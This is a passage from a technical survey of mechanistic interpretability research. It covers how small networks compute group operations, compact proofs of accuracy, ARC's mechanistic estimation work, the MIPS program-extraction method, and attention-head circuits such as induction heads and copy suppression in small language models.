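where c⁻¹ undoes c and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when c⁻¹ exactly undoes the combination of a and b, which makes c the right answer. For addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the frequencies of the Fourier method are simply the different representations of that group.

For the cards, one representation gives each answer a score equal to the number of cards it puts in the right place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and an answer with two cards exchanged scores 2. A second representation, called the sign, adds 1 if the answer is an even number of exchanges from the right one and subtracts 1 if it is an odd number. The total is 5 for the right answer and at most 2 for any other. Chughtai and colleagues found that their main network used exactly these two representations, which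 explained 85% of the variance in its scores. Other networks, or the same one trained from a different random start, often used other representations.

Later that year, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) gave a different explanation of the same kind of network, based on sets called cosets. For example, all the rearrangements that move card 2 to place 4 form a coset. On this account, the two inputs to a neuron cancel when the combined rearrangement belongs to the neuron's coset. When it doesn't, the neuron can become active and shift the scores towards answers outside the coset. The network finds the answer by elimination, without any neuron having to multiply matrices.

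Each paper reported experiments that supported its account. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) concluded that both had described single neurons correctly but neither had explained how the neurons work together. The first paper treated the ReLU step as a black box. The second did not specify how strongly a neuron responds to rearrangements outside its set, although the network's final answer depends on that response.

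In terms of cards, their own account works like this. Give each of the five places a different number, h₁ to h₅. For every card and every final place there is a neuron that computes

ReLU(hᵣ − hₛ),

where s is the place to which the first rearrangement moves the card, and r is the place from which the second one fills the final place. If r and s are the same, the card does end up there, and the neuron is inactive. If the neuron is active, it lowers the score of every answer that puts this card in this place.

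The right answer never loses points in this way, but every wrong answer does. A wrong answer assigns each card to a place, which gives five differences hᵣ − hₛ. These differences sum to zero because each of the five numbers appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Since they are not all zero, at least one is positive, and the neuron for it is active. The method takes 25 neurons, or 25 groups of neurons that act as one.

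The same reasoning explains why, in the earlier results, networks learn one representation of S₅ much more often than another whose matrices are the same size. Wu and colleagues calculated that the one learned more often needs at least 25 neurons and the other at least 100.

They then turned both the coset account and their own into compact proofs that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. The 100 networks they tested, all trained on S₅, had an average accuracy of essentially 100%.

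| Method | Average accuracy guaranteed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not stated |
| Joint account, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Joint account, the 55 networks that fit it on inspection | 91.7% | not stated |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was near 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the rest. Many of the failures had a visible cause. Some networks lacked neurons for certain combinations of card and place, and in others the numbers h differed from neuron to neuron. Wu and colleagues say they understand only about half of the networks.

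The coset account could still be true despite the guarantee of 0%, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues allow that theirs may have been too pessimistic. But they also repeated the coset paper's ablation-style experiments on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results again favored it. Passing those experiments is therefore only weak evidence for an explanation, although failing them could have shown that it was false.

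### What the task contributes

Researchers could get this far partly because addition has an exact answer, so any departure from the formula must come from the network or the explanation. With faint curves, by contrast, it was hard to tell whether the neuron or the label was wrong.

Symmetry makes the explanation short. For every pair of numbers a and b, adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the sum unchanged, so a network can treat all numbers alike. In the network that He and colleagues studied, each neuron has 23 input weights and 23 output weights. Four numbers (a frequency, a phase and two strengths) describe all 46 weights almost perfectly. The symmetry of the curve detectors is much less exact.

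Mathematicians had also worked out long ago which functions suit each symmetry, so researchers had a list of candidate features before they examined the network. Having the right list matters a great deal. Earlier work on multiplication modulo a prime had found that networks use all the ordinary frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead writes each nonzero input as a power of a fixed number and labels it by its exponent. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, with 5 = 3⁵ and 4 = 3⁴. To multiply 5 by 4, one adds the exponents to get 9, subtracts 6 because the powers repeat after six steps, and finds 3³ = 6. Multiplication thus becomes addition on a circle where the numbers are arranged in a different order, and the clock account applies again. Theoretical work now suggests that this kind of account is general. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral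 Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the analysis to arbitrary finite groups, and *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) finds that networks which combine a whole sequence of elements learn the representations one after another.

Finally, researchers can easily generate every possible input, so they can measure an explanation's error across all of them instead of estimating it from a sample. Training also takes little compute, so a group that has explained one network can train a hundred more to see whether the explanation still holds. Wu and colleagues did this and found networks that their account does not cover, all of which had learned to combine rearrangements about as well as the others.

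## Small networks explained to a measured standard

The compact proofs about card rearrangements gave nearly full guarantees for some networks and none for others. The guarantee for a single network can also vary widely, depending on how much of the network's explanation the proof uses. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* showed this for transformers on a simpler task, picking the largest of four numbers.

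### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, from different random starts, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention head and no MLP layer. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

The head attends more to larger numbers. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets relative to the others by about 3.4. On the sequence 10, 50, 52, 20, the head gives about 92% of its attention to 52 and nearly all the rest to 50. It then copies what it attends to into the output, so 52 gets the highest score. The copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, which matters in roughly 0.01% of sequences. The order of the numbers has almost no effect.

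Gross and colleagues turned this seemingly complete explanation into a proof in 102 different ways. The table below shows four of them, with averages over all 151 networks. The last column gives how many numbers one would still need to describe the network's behaviour if everything the proof relies on were true.

| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
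| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Check two numbers at a time and assume the worst about the rest | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| The same, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 31.6% | 2 million | 4,000 |

The second method works because the head's output is a weighted average. A mixture of two smaller numbers can't push the network's output further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone, so the method only has to check sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and one other. This takes about four million times less computation than running every sequence and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

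The third method loses much more because it looks for the worst case of each part separately. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but the separate worst cases are 0 and −10, so the proof must allow for a total of −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving most of what two parts share into one of them before looking for the worst case. Without that step, the guarantee was only 34.9%.

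Such losses also build up from one matrix to the next. A single pattern describes the attention scores almost perfectly and is about 620 times stronger than the next. But when the researchers simplified each of the matrices behind those scores separately, the worst-case bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that such errors often cancel for no short reason.

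The guarantees partly reflect how well the explanation fits the network. Among proofs of equal length, those for networks whose attention came closer to a single pattern gave better guarantees. The researchers found no way to bound the copying step with little computation, partly because they did not understand how the network copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions.

### Ten parameters in full

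The Alignment Research Center asks for a mechanistic estimate, which is weaker than a proof. It is a best guess at a network's accuracy, deduced from the network's weights instead of from sample runs. The center published *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand networks fully.

The center scores an estimate by comparing its squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. It also uses surprise accounting, under which a network is fully understood if the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. For example, choosing the best of 1,024 random networks amounts to 10 bits of optimisation.

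The center has spent the longest time studying networks that output the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks are recurrent, so they read one number at a time and update the same few neurons after each. The smallest has two neurons, A and B, and reads two numbers, x and y, drawn from a standard normal distribution. With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one.

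This network has ten weights and no biases. One can rescale the neurons, without changing what the network computes, so that the input weights become 1 and −1. After the first number, the activations are

A = ReLU(x), B = ReLU(−x),

and after the second they are

A′ = ReLU(y − pA + qB), B′ = ReLU(−y + rA − sB).

In the trained network, p and s are between 0 and 1, while q and r are at least 1. The score for answering "y" minus the score for answering "x" is

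D = vB′ − uA′,

where u and v are positive. D should be positive when y is the smaller number and negative when x is.

If p, q, r and s were all 1 and u equalled v, D would be proportional to x − y and the network would never make a mistake. The center built this version by hand. In the trained network the constants differ from 1, and D follows a different formula in each of six regions.

| Region | Active neurons | D |
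|---|---|---|
| x > 0, y above rx | A | u(px − y) |
| x > 0, y between px and rx | A and B | (up + vr)x − (u + v)y |
| x > 0, y below px | B | v(rx − y) |
| x < 0, y above sx | A | u(qx − y) |
| x < 0, y between qx and sx | A and B | (uq + vs)x − (u + v)y |
| x < 0, y below qx | B | v(sx − y) |

The network is always right where only one neuron is active. In the top row, y is above rx and therefore also above px, so D is negative, as it should be when y is larger than x. The other three cases work the same way.

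The answer should switch at the line y = x. Where both neurons are active, it switches at y = kx, where k is the coefficient of x divided by that of y. Training brought k to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹) of 1 in both regions, so when x is 1, the network can be wrong only if y is within about 0.0005 of 1.

Pairs of normally distributed numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the share of a full turn that lies between the lines y = x and y = kx. A slope that differs from 1 by 1/2,048 turns the line by half that amount in radians. There is one such wedge on each side of the origin, which gives

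2 × ½ × (1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

The measured error rate is very close to the calculated value. The calculation takes only a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

The center counts a yes-or-no check as 1 bit and a match to 1 part in 2¹¹ as 11 bits.

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights, and whether p, q, r and s are above or below 1 | 14 |
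| Which coefficient is larger in each region with one active neuron | 4 |
| Whether k is within 1 part in 2¹¹ of 1 in both other regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains once these facts are known. The 4 bits in the middle look redundant, because the ratio of the coefficients in those regions is p, q, r or s, which the first step has already compared with 1. Without those 4 bits the total would be 36. The center considers 40 bits a plausible amount of optimisation for the network, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. That is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the explanation seems to cover everything worth knowing about these ten weights.

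### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking every region soon becomes impractical, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The center next studied a network with four neurons and 32 parameters, which reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The center thought that checking each region separately would no longer be an adequate explanation, so it looked for approximate symmetries.

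A symmetry can reduce the checking needed for the ten-parameter network. If p = s, q = r and u = v, then changing the signs of both x and y exchanges the roles of A and B and reverses the sign of D. The lower three rows of the table then follow from the upper three. Someone still has to check that the weights have the symmetry, and any departure from it adds error. But in a deeper network, a few checks on the weights can replace checks on a great many regions.

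For the 32-parameter network, the center produced two estimates that use different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. They roughly match the efficiency of sampling. The center believes it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it is about the smaller one. It also used the analysis to build an improved version by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

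The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Here the center looked for features and found a readable group of five neurons. Two of them, neurons 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far. At each new number x they compute approximately

N₂′ = ReLU(N₂ + N₄), N₄′ = ReLU(x − N₂ − N₄).

The sum of neurons 2 and 4 is the running maximum, or zero if every number so far is negative. For example, on the inputs 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3, the pair (N₂, N₄) goes from (0, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.7) to (1.2, 0), and the sums are 0.5, 1.2 and 1.2. Neuron 4 equals the amount by which the latest number raised the maximum, so neuron 2 equals the maximum of the earlier numbers.

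Neurons 6, 7 and 1 build on this pair. Neuron 7 computes the running maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 6 does the same with a maximum that leaves out the second-to-last number, and neuron 1 with a maximum that leaves out the third-to-last. These leave-one-out maxima are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. For 3, 9 and 7, leaving out 9 gives 7, while leaving out 3 or 7 still gives 9.

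By extending the idea to all ten positions, the center built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16. The center can describe five of those 16 with short formulas. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and the center could not match them to neurons in the handmade network. It also had no explanation of how the errors in its approximate formulas affect the answers. It therefore has no adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

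### Later attempts on the larger network

The center invited others to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as sampling does. Sampling is hard to beat because one run of the network takes only about 2,900 multiplications. Testing it on 1,000 random sequences therefore takes fewer than three million, and typically gives the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points.

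Several readers attempted the challenge. In the comments on *AlgZoo*, one approximated the inputs to neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, weighted by how long ago the largest had appeared. The approximation explained 99% of the variance, but the reader could only partly explain how the network's weights produce the pattern and had not studied most of the other neurons.

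Martin Keane got further in explaining the network. When he set every input except the two largest to zero, its accuracy rose to 100%, so its mistakes depend on the other eight numbers. Removing almost any neuron severely damaged its performance. The activations as a whole seemed to follow a spiral over time, and the output weights converted the position along the spiral into an answer. A smaller correction depended on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

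The center asked Keane to turn this into an estimate of accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in runs. Keane worked out which neurons are active after each large input. This determines whether each ReLU passes its input on or outputs zero, so the remaining steps can be multiplied into a single matrix. But each pair of positions of the two largest numbers has its own matrix, and the analysis still did not produce an accuracy estimate.

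Nobody appears to have published a successful estimate since then. In June 2026, the center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still described the problem for trained networks as hard "even for tiny models".

AI systems may help, since they can read far more weights than a person can. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, describes a report by Takehi and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined a small network's weights and identified the game it had learned to play, and repaired a failing control network by changing 3.5% of its weights. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, without any tools. The model did local arithmetic well and worked out that one network had stopped training after about three steps. But it seemed to rely on familiar datasets to interpret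 what it found. It described a network trained on satellite images as an animal classifier, and when Ahmed changed the order of the output labels in another network, it got every class name wrong.

Ahmed found no sign that the model traced the computation through the middle layers. Most of these tests were single runs, and a model that could write and run code might do much better. Neither study covered the AlgZoo problem of deducing how often a network fails, which is much harder than identifying the network's task.

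### Networks turned into Python

An earlier automated method, MIPS, explained many recurrent networks completely, in the sense that it replaced them with short programs. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested MIPS on 62 tasks with lists of whole numbers or bits. MIPS produced a program with 100% accuracy for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, but it failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved.

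MIPS first searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights without changing what the network computes and records the hidden state, the list of activations the network carries from one step to the next. On these tasks, the states often form tight clusters. Clusters at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, are 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, so MIPS replaces them with those whole numbers. The network then becomes a lookup table from one set of whole numbers to another, and MIPS searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table.

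When the task was adding two binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, which represent two bits: the current digit of the answer and the carry. The resulting program adds the digits in turn and carries a 1 when needed. Michaud and colleagues used a proof checker to confirm that the program adds binary numbers of any length correctly.

The simplification step matters as much as the search for a formula. Without it, the program for adding the last five numbers was full of constants such as 198 and 483, and was no use to a reader even though it described the network's computation. The simplified program described the same computation using five variables that just stored the last five numbers.

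Networks for many of the 32 tasks could be explained because the tasks require very little computation. Fourteen of them only repeat an earlier item or add up recent ones, which a network can do with weighted sums alone. The benchmark also left out any task that the recurrent networks failed to learn perfectly. A program for a perfect network only has to reproduce the right answers, but an account of the 432-parameter network also has to explain why 4.7% of its answers are wrong.

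MIPS works only under narrow conditions. It found no program for tracking the largest number seen so far, which is only one part of the AlgZoo task. It handled running addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 through 8. Some networks, including those that find the most common item in a list, store information in continuous quantities, so their states do not form clusters. In others, noise put a few wrong entries into the lookup table, and no short formula fitted it, although a person could still recognise the rule. AlgZoo's networks for finding the second-largest number read continuous numbers, so there is no reason to expect them to form a short list of states.

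### Estimating a network without running it

The center no longer expects people to read its explanations. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, say that an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, as long as an algorithm can use it to estimate the network's behaviour. In their example, a harmful output occurs only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs, and multiply them.

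ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives the average-case version, which says that for any network design and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Winer explains it as a rule against assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to every part of the network as well as to the whole.

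The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of networks with random weights without running them. This is simple for a single neuron. If its weights are 3 and 4 and its inputs are independent and standard normal, their weighted sum is normal with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The neuron's average output after the ReLU is then 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

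In the next layer, the inputs are no longer independent or normally distributed. The method therefore passes a summary of the activations from layer to layer, starting with their averages and covariances. The summary can also include higher cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. More terms give a better estimate but take more computation.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for small enough errors and a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they also tested ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. In some cases, the algorithm matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the computation. Its advantage was greatest for rare events. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026)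 reports that, with computation similar to that of N sample runs, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. Sampling with that much computation would usually produce no such event.

The method gets worse as networks get deeper. The center and AIcrowd, a platform for programming contests, set up a competition to find better methods. Its main phase used random networks with 32 layers, up from eight in the warm-up, according to the announcement *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*.

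*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to other random problems, such as estimating the share of possible solutions that satisfy a random set of logical conditions. None of these problems has learned parameters either. Hilton compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, to trained networks, is still missing and will probably be much harder. The results show that one can sometimes predict a network's average behavior from its weights with less compute than running it takes, but they do not explain any learned feature.

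The center had also hoped to prove a stronger conjecture, which requires a mechanistic estimator to be slightly faster than sampling. The squared error of an average of N samples is typically proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over all N grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. The conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the corresponding sum finite. Unlike "mechanistic", having a finite sum is an exactly defined property, so AI systems could have searched for estimators that have it.

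In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) found such estimators for several problems. But on 4 December 2026 they announced that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a key form of the conjecture, and that they had checked the counterexample with the proof checker Lean. The counterexample makes the main conjecture very likely false, but it does not contradict the matching sampling principle, which requires an estimator only to equal sampling. The center had spent about a person-year on the stronger conjecture. It now considers this a mistake, partly because it was predictable that AI systems would soon be able to settle such a formal problem.

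## Attention heads in small language models

A language model trained on ordinary text has too many parts to explain at once, so researchers began with single attention heads and small groups of them. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, has 144 heads in 12 layers. Researchers can try to explain what a head does on a chosen task, such as finishing one kind of sentence, or what it does on all text. Explaining a chosen task is much easier, because researchers pick the inputs and can leave out other jobs the head may do elsewhere. Three explanations from 2022 and 2023 were among the most detailed of their time. The first two, of induction heads and of a circuit for names, cover chosen inputs, and only the third, of copy suppression, was meant to cover all text.

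### Induction heads

When a text repeats itself, a model can predict the next token by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what came after it. Elhage and colleagues found attention heads that do this and called them induction heads. Suppose that a story has mentioned "Mr. Dursley" and now reads "Mrs. Durs". The model splits the surname into "D", "urs" and "ley", and two heads in different layers supply the missing "ley":

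1. At the first "ley", a previous-token head attends one token back and adds a record to the residual stream that the preceding token was "urs".
2. At the second "urs", an induction head in a later layer compares the current token with such records. The best match is at the first "ley", so the head attends there and raises the score for "ley".

The method also works on random tokens, since it depends only on repetition. But *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) acknowledges that the original definition was vague and covered several behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together.

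Redwood Research tested the two-step explanation with causal scrubbing, its activation-swapping test. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLP layers, in which two second-layer heads looked like induction heads. The researchers scored only predictions that follow tokens they had selected because induction is especially helpful after them. The loss on these predictions was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two heads ran on an unrelated text. The explanation therefore had to account for an increase of 0.053.

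The explanation consists of three claims about where an induction head gets its information. Tested separately, the claim that the head copies the attended token directly recovered 90% of the difference, the claim that it finds the match only through the previous-token head recovered 79%, and the claim that it searches only for the current token recovered 51%. All three together recovered 35%, and the researchers then added what was missing from the explanation.

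| What the explanation includes | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| The two-step story | 35% |
| The other first-layer heads, ignoring how their attention varies with the text | 62% |
| The last three tokens, in both the search and the match | 76% |
| Three first-layer heads that act as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |
| Some exceptions in the previous-token head, for example after quotation marks and "a" | 89% |

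The last three tokens help because a match on both "D" and "urs" is better evidence of a repetition than a match on "urs" alone. The researchers also reached 91% by leaving several first-layer heads unrestricted, but they preferred the more specific versions, which specify what those heads do. The 89% applies only to the selected tokens, and the score on all tokens is lower.

Later work on larger models found the same division between simple copying and complicated matching. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt". The heads that copy "Sally" match names in general and also names of aunts and uncles. If the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text ends with "Aunt Mary", a match on "the token after Mary" contributes independently.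 In the same model, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a head that matches rhymes. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" and copies it as literally as in the two-step story, although the matching is looser.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports that some heads copy whole words or concepts, while others copy single tokens. With the token-level heads ablated, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

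Researchers have also revised their view of what induction heads are for. The 2022 paper argued that they play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested 12 models by giving them ten worked examples of a task and then a new case. Performance depended mainly on other heads, called function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task. Because some heads score highly as both kinds, Yin and Steinhardt also removed induction heads while leaving the strongest function-vector heads in place. In models with over a billion parameters, this did about as much harm as removing random heads.

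Earlier research instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. So the two-step mechanism is real, but it explains less of how models learn a task from examples than researchers first thought.

### A circuit for names

Indirect object identification means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John handed a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. One can solve the task by listing the names, discarding any that appear twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 of the model's attention heads, in seven groups, carry out this method.

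| Group | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to "went" and record that the name is a repeat |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | At the final "to", fetch these records and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
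| Name movers | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name movers | Raise the score for "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The output of the induction heads here mainly indicates where the first "John" is, instead of predicting the next token as it does in repeated text. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the name to avoid and its position, and the position has more effect.

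Wang and colleagues measured performance as the score for the correct name minus the score for the other one. The whole model averaged 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, making it 87% faithful. In the completeness test, removing random sets of heads, or a whole group at a time, from both the circuit and the model produced only small differences between them. But a search that chose heads one by one to widen the gap found sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, close to the whole model's average of 3.56. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not interpret them. They also did not explain how the S-inhibition heads select what to attend to.

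The researchers had tested the circuit on sentences from 15 templates. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary was happy" in the middle, so that both names appear twice. The proposed method discards repeated names, so it should then fail because no names are left. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" in most cases, with an average margin of 2.12, and the circuit's margin was larger, at 2.72. With a third "Mary", the model's margin fell to 1.23, while the circuit's rose to 3.17.

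The circuit did better than the whole model because researchers test circuits by replacing everything outside them with averages. The heads that detect repeats then receive information about only the second "John", so they can detect only "John" as a repeat, and "John" is always the wrong answer. In the whole model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between "John" and the repeated "Mary". When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits for these sentences, they found all the same heads with some extra connections, so the list of heads generalized better than the account of what the heads compute.

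Even the original sentences involve more than one mechanism. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, depending on whether the correct name came first or second. When it came second, one of the name movers relied on four earlier heads that marked it as the second item in a pair. When it came first, the same name mover relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues consider them suggestive rather than conclusive. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits instead clustered by wording. The clusters in both models do not depend on the descriptions, and they show that averaging over all the templates can hide several mechanisms behind one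 list of heads.

The circuit also explains the model's correct answers much better than its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences and found 884 in which it scored the wrong name above the right one. The circuit matched 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 15% of its wrong ones. This failure barely changes an average score because the model's mistakes are so rare.

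Zhang and colleagues then added 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence. On a new set of sentences, the share of mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. The extended circuit reproduced 137 more mistakes than the original. In 107 of those cases, it returned to the correct name when the researchers replaced what the added heads took from the object, such as "bone", with what they would have taken from "snack". The object therefore affects the choice of name, although the original method depends only on the names.

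### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers when they removed all three main name movers and the circuit's score fell by only 5%. Eight other heads had begun to copy the correct name. Before the removal, four of them had behaved much like name movers, while the others had attended to both names or copied the wrong one.

When an attention head is removed, another head may compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and it can make ablation results badly misleading. Suppose that a main head adds 3 to the score for "Mary", and that a backup head adds 2.7, but only when the main head is missing. Removing the main head then lowers the score by 0.3, removing the backup changes nothing, and removing both lowers it by 3. Someone who removes one head at a time would conclude that neither matters much. Inspecting only the intact model would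 reveal the main head but might miss the backup, which adds nothing while the main head is present.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of removing each head both in the intact model and after the main name movers have been removed. Heads whose effect grows are likely backups. Given a randomly chosen known backup and another randomly chosen head, the method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. Adding the heads it selected to an incomplete circuit reduced the circuit's incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24. The method works only if researchers already know which main heads to remove. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the method no longer found these backups.

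Self-repair also occurs outside sentences about Mary and John. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in models of several families and sizes when they ablated single heads on text like the models' training data. The repair was usually partial, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the missing head, so an ablation result can't be corrected by a fixed percentage. Some of the repair comes from a rescaling step before the final scores, which changes the size of every remaining contribution when one is removed.

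Kamath and colleagues probably encountered the same effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", they had to alter between 3% and 10% of its heads. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

### Copy suppression

The negative name movers looked odd in the circuit for names because they lower the score of the correct answer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They found that the head mainly lowers the score of a word that earlier layers predict and that has already appeared in the text, which is useful on ordinary text. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love", because words that have appeared once are likely to appear again. The head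 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. In the sentence about the store, earlier layers predict "Mary", which has also appeared before, so the head lowers its score even though it is the correct answer.

McDougall and colleagues used the weights to calculate which earlier token the head would attend to most if the model were predicting a given token. For 96% of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token itself. They also used the weights to calculate how the head changes the scores when it attends to a token. For 85% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose scores fell most.

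To measure how much of the head's role this explains, they replaced its output with a restricted version. This kept only the earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting, the top 5%, and only the part of the output that lowers each token's own score. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the originals and compared this with the movement after removing the head's direct effect entirely:

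effect explained = 1 − (average change with the restricted head) / (average change with the head removed).

For example, if removing the head changes the predictions by 0.100 on this measure and restricting it changes them by 0.023, the explanation accounts for 77% of the effect. The actual result was 76.9%, rising to 88% on the 1% of predictions where the head matters most.

The 76.9% is lower than the 89% for induction heads or the 87% for the circuit for names, but the result is more ambitious, because researchers measured the other two on inputs chosen to suit the explanation. The three percentages also have different baselines, so one cannot use them to rank the accounts. The 76.9% covers only the head's direct effect on the output, which accounts for most of its influence on the loss. The account explains what the head does to the output better than it explains when the head is active.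 The restricted version takes the strength of the head's attention from the model instead of predicting it, and McDougall and colleagues say that they do not explain exactly when, or how strongly, copy suppression occurs.

Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair in the circuit for names. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the negative heads lower its score less. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair to copy suppression. The backup heads use another mechanism, which the researchers could only partly explain.

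### Heads on all text

The head that suppresses copying may be unusually simple. Luger and colleagues built a tool for examining heads over a broad range of text and found that a head's general behaviour rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was known to help measure the length of a line of text. It also connects the pieces of long words that the model has split into several tokens, and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". These three jobs cover most of the examples they examined. When they tried each year from 1000 to 1999 in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. This was narrower than the seemingly obvious rule, which covered all these years because the model splits them all this way.

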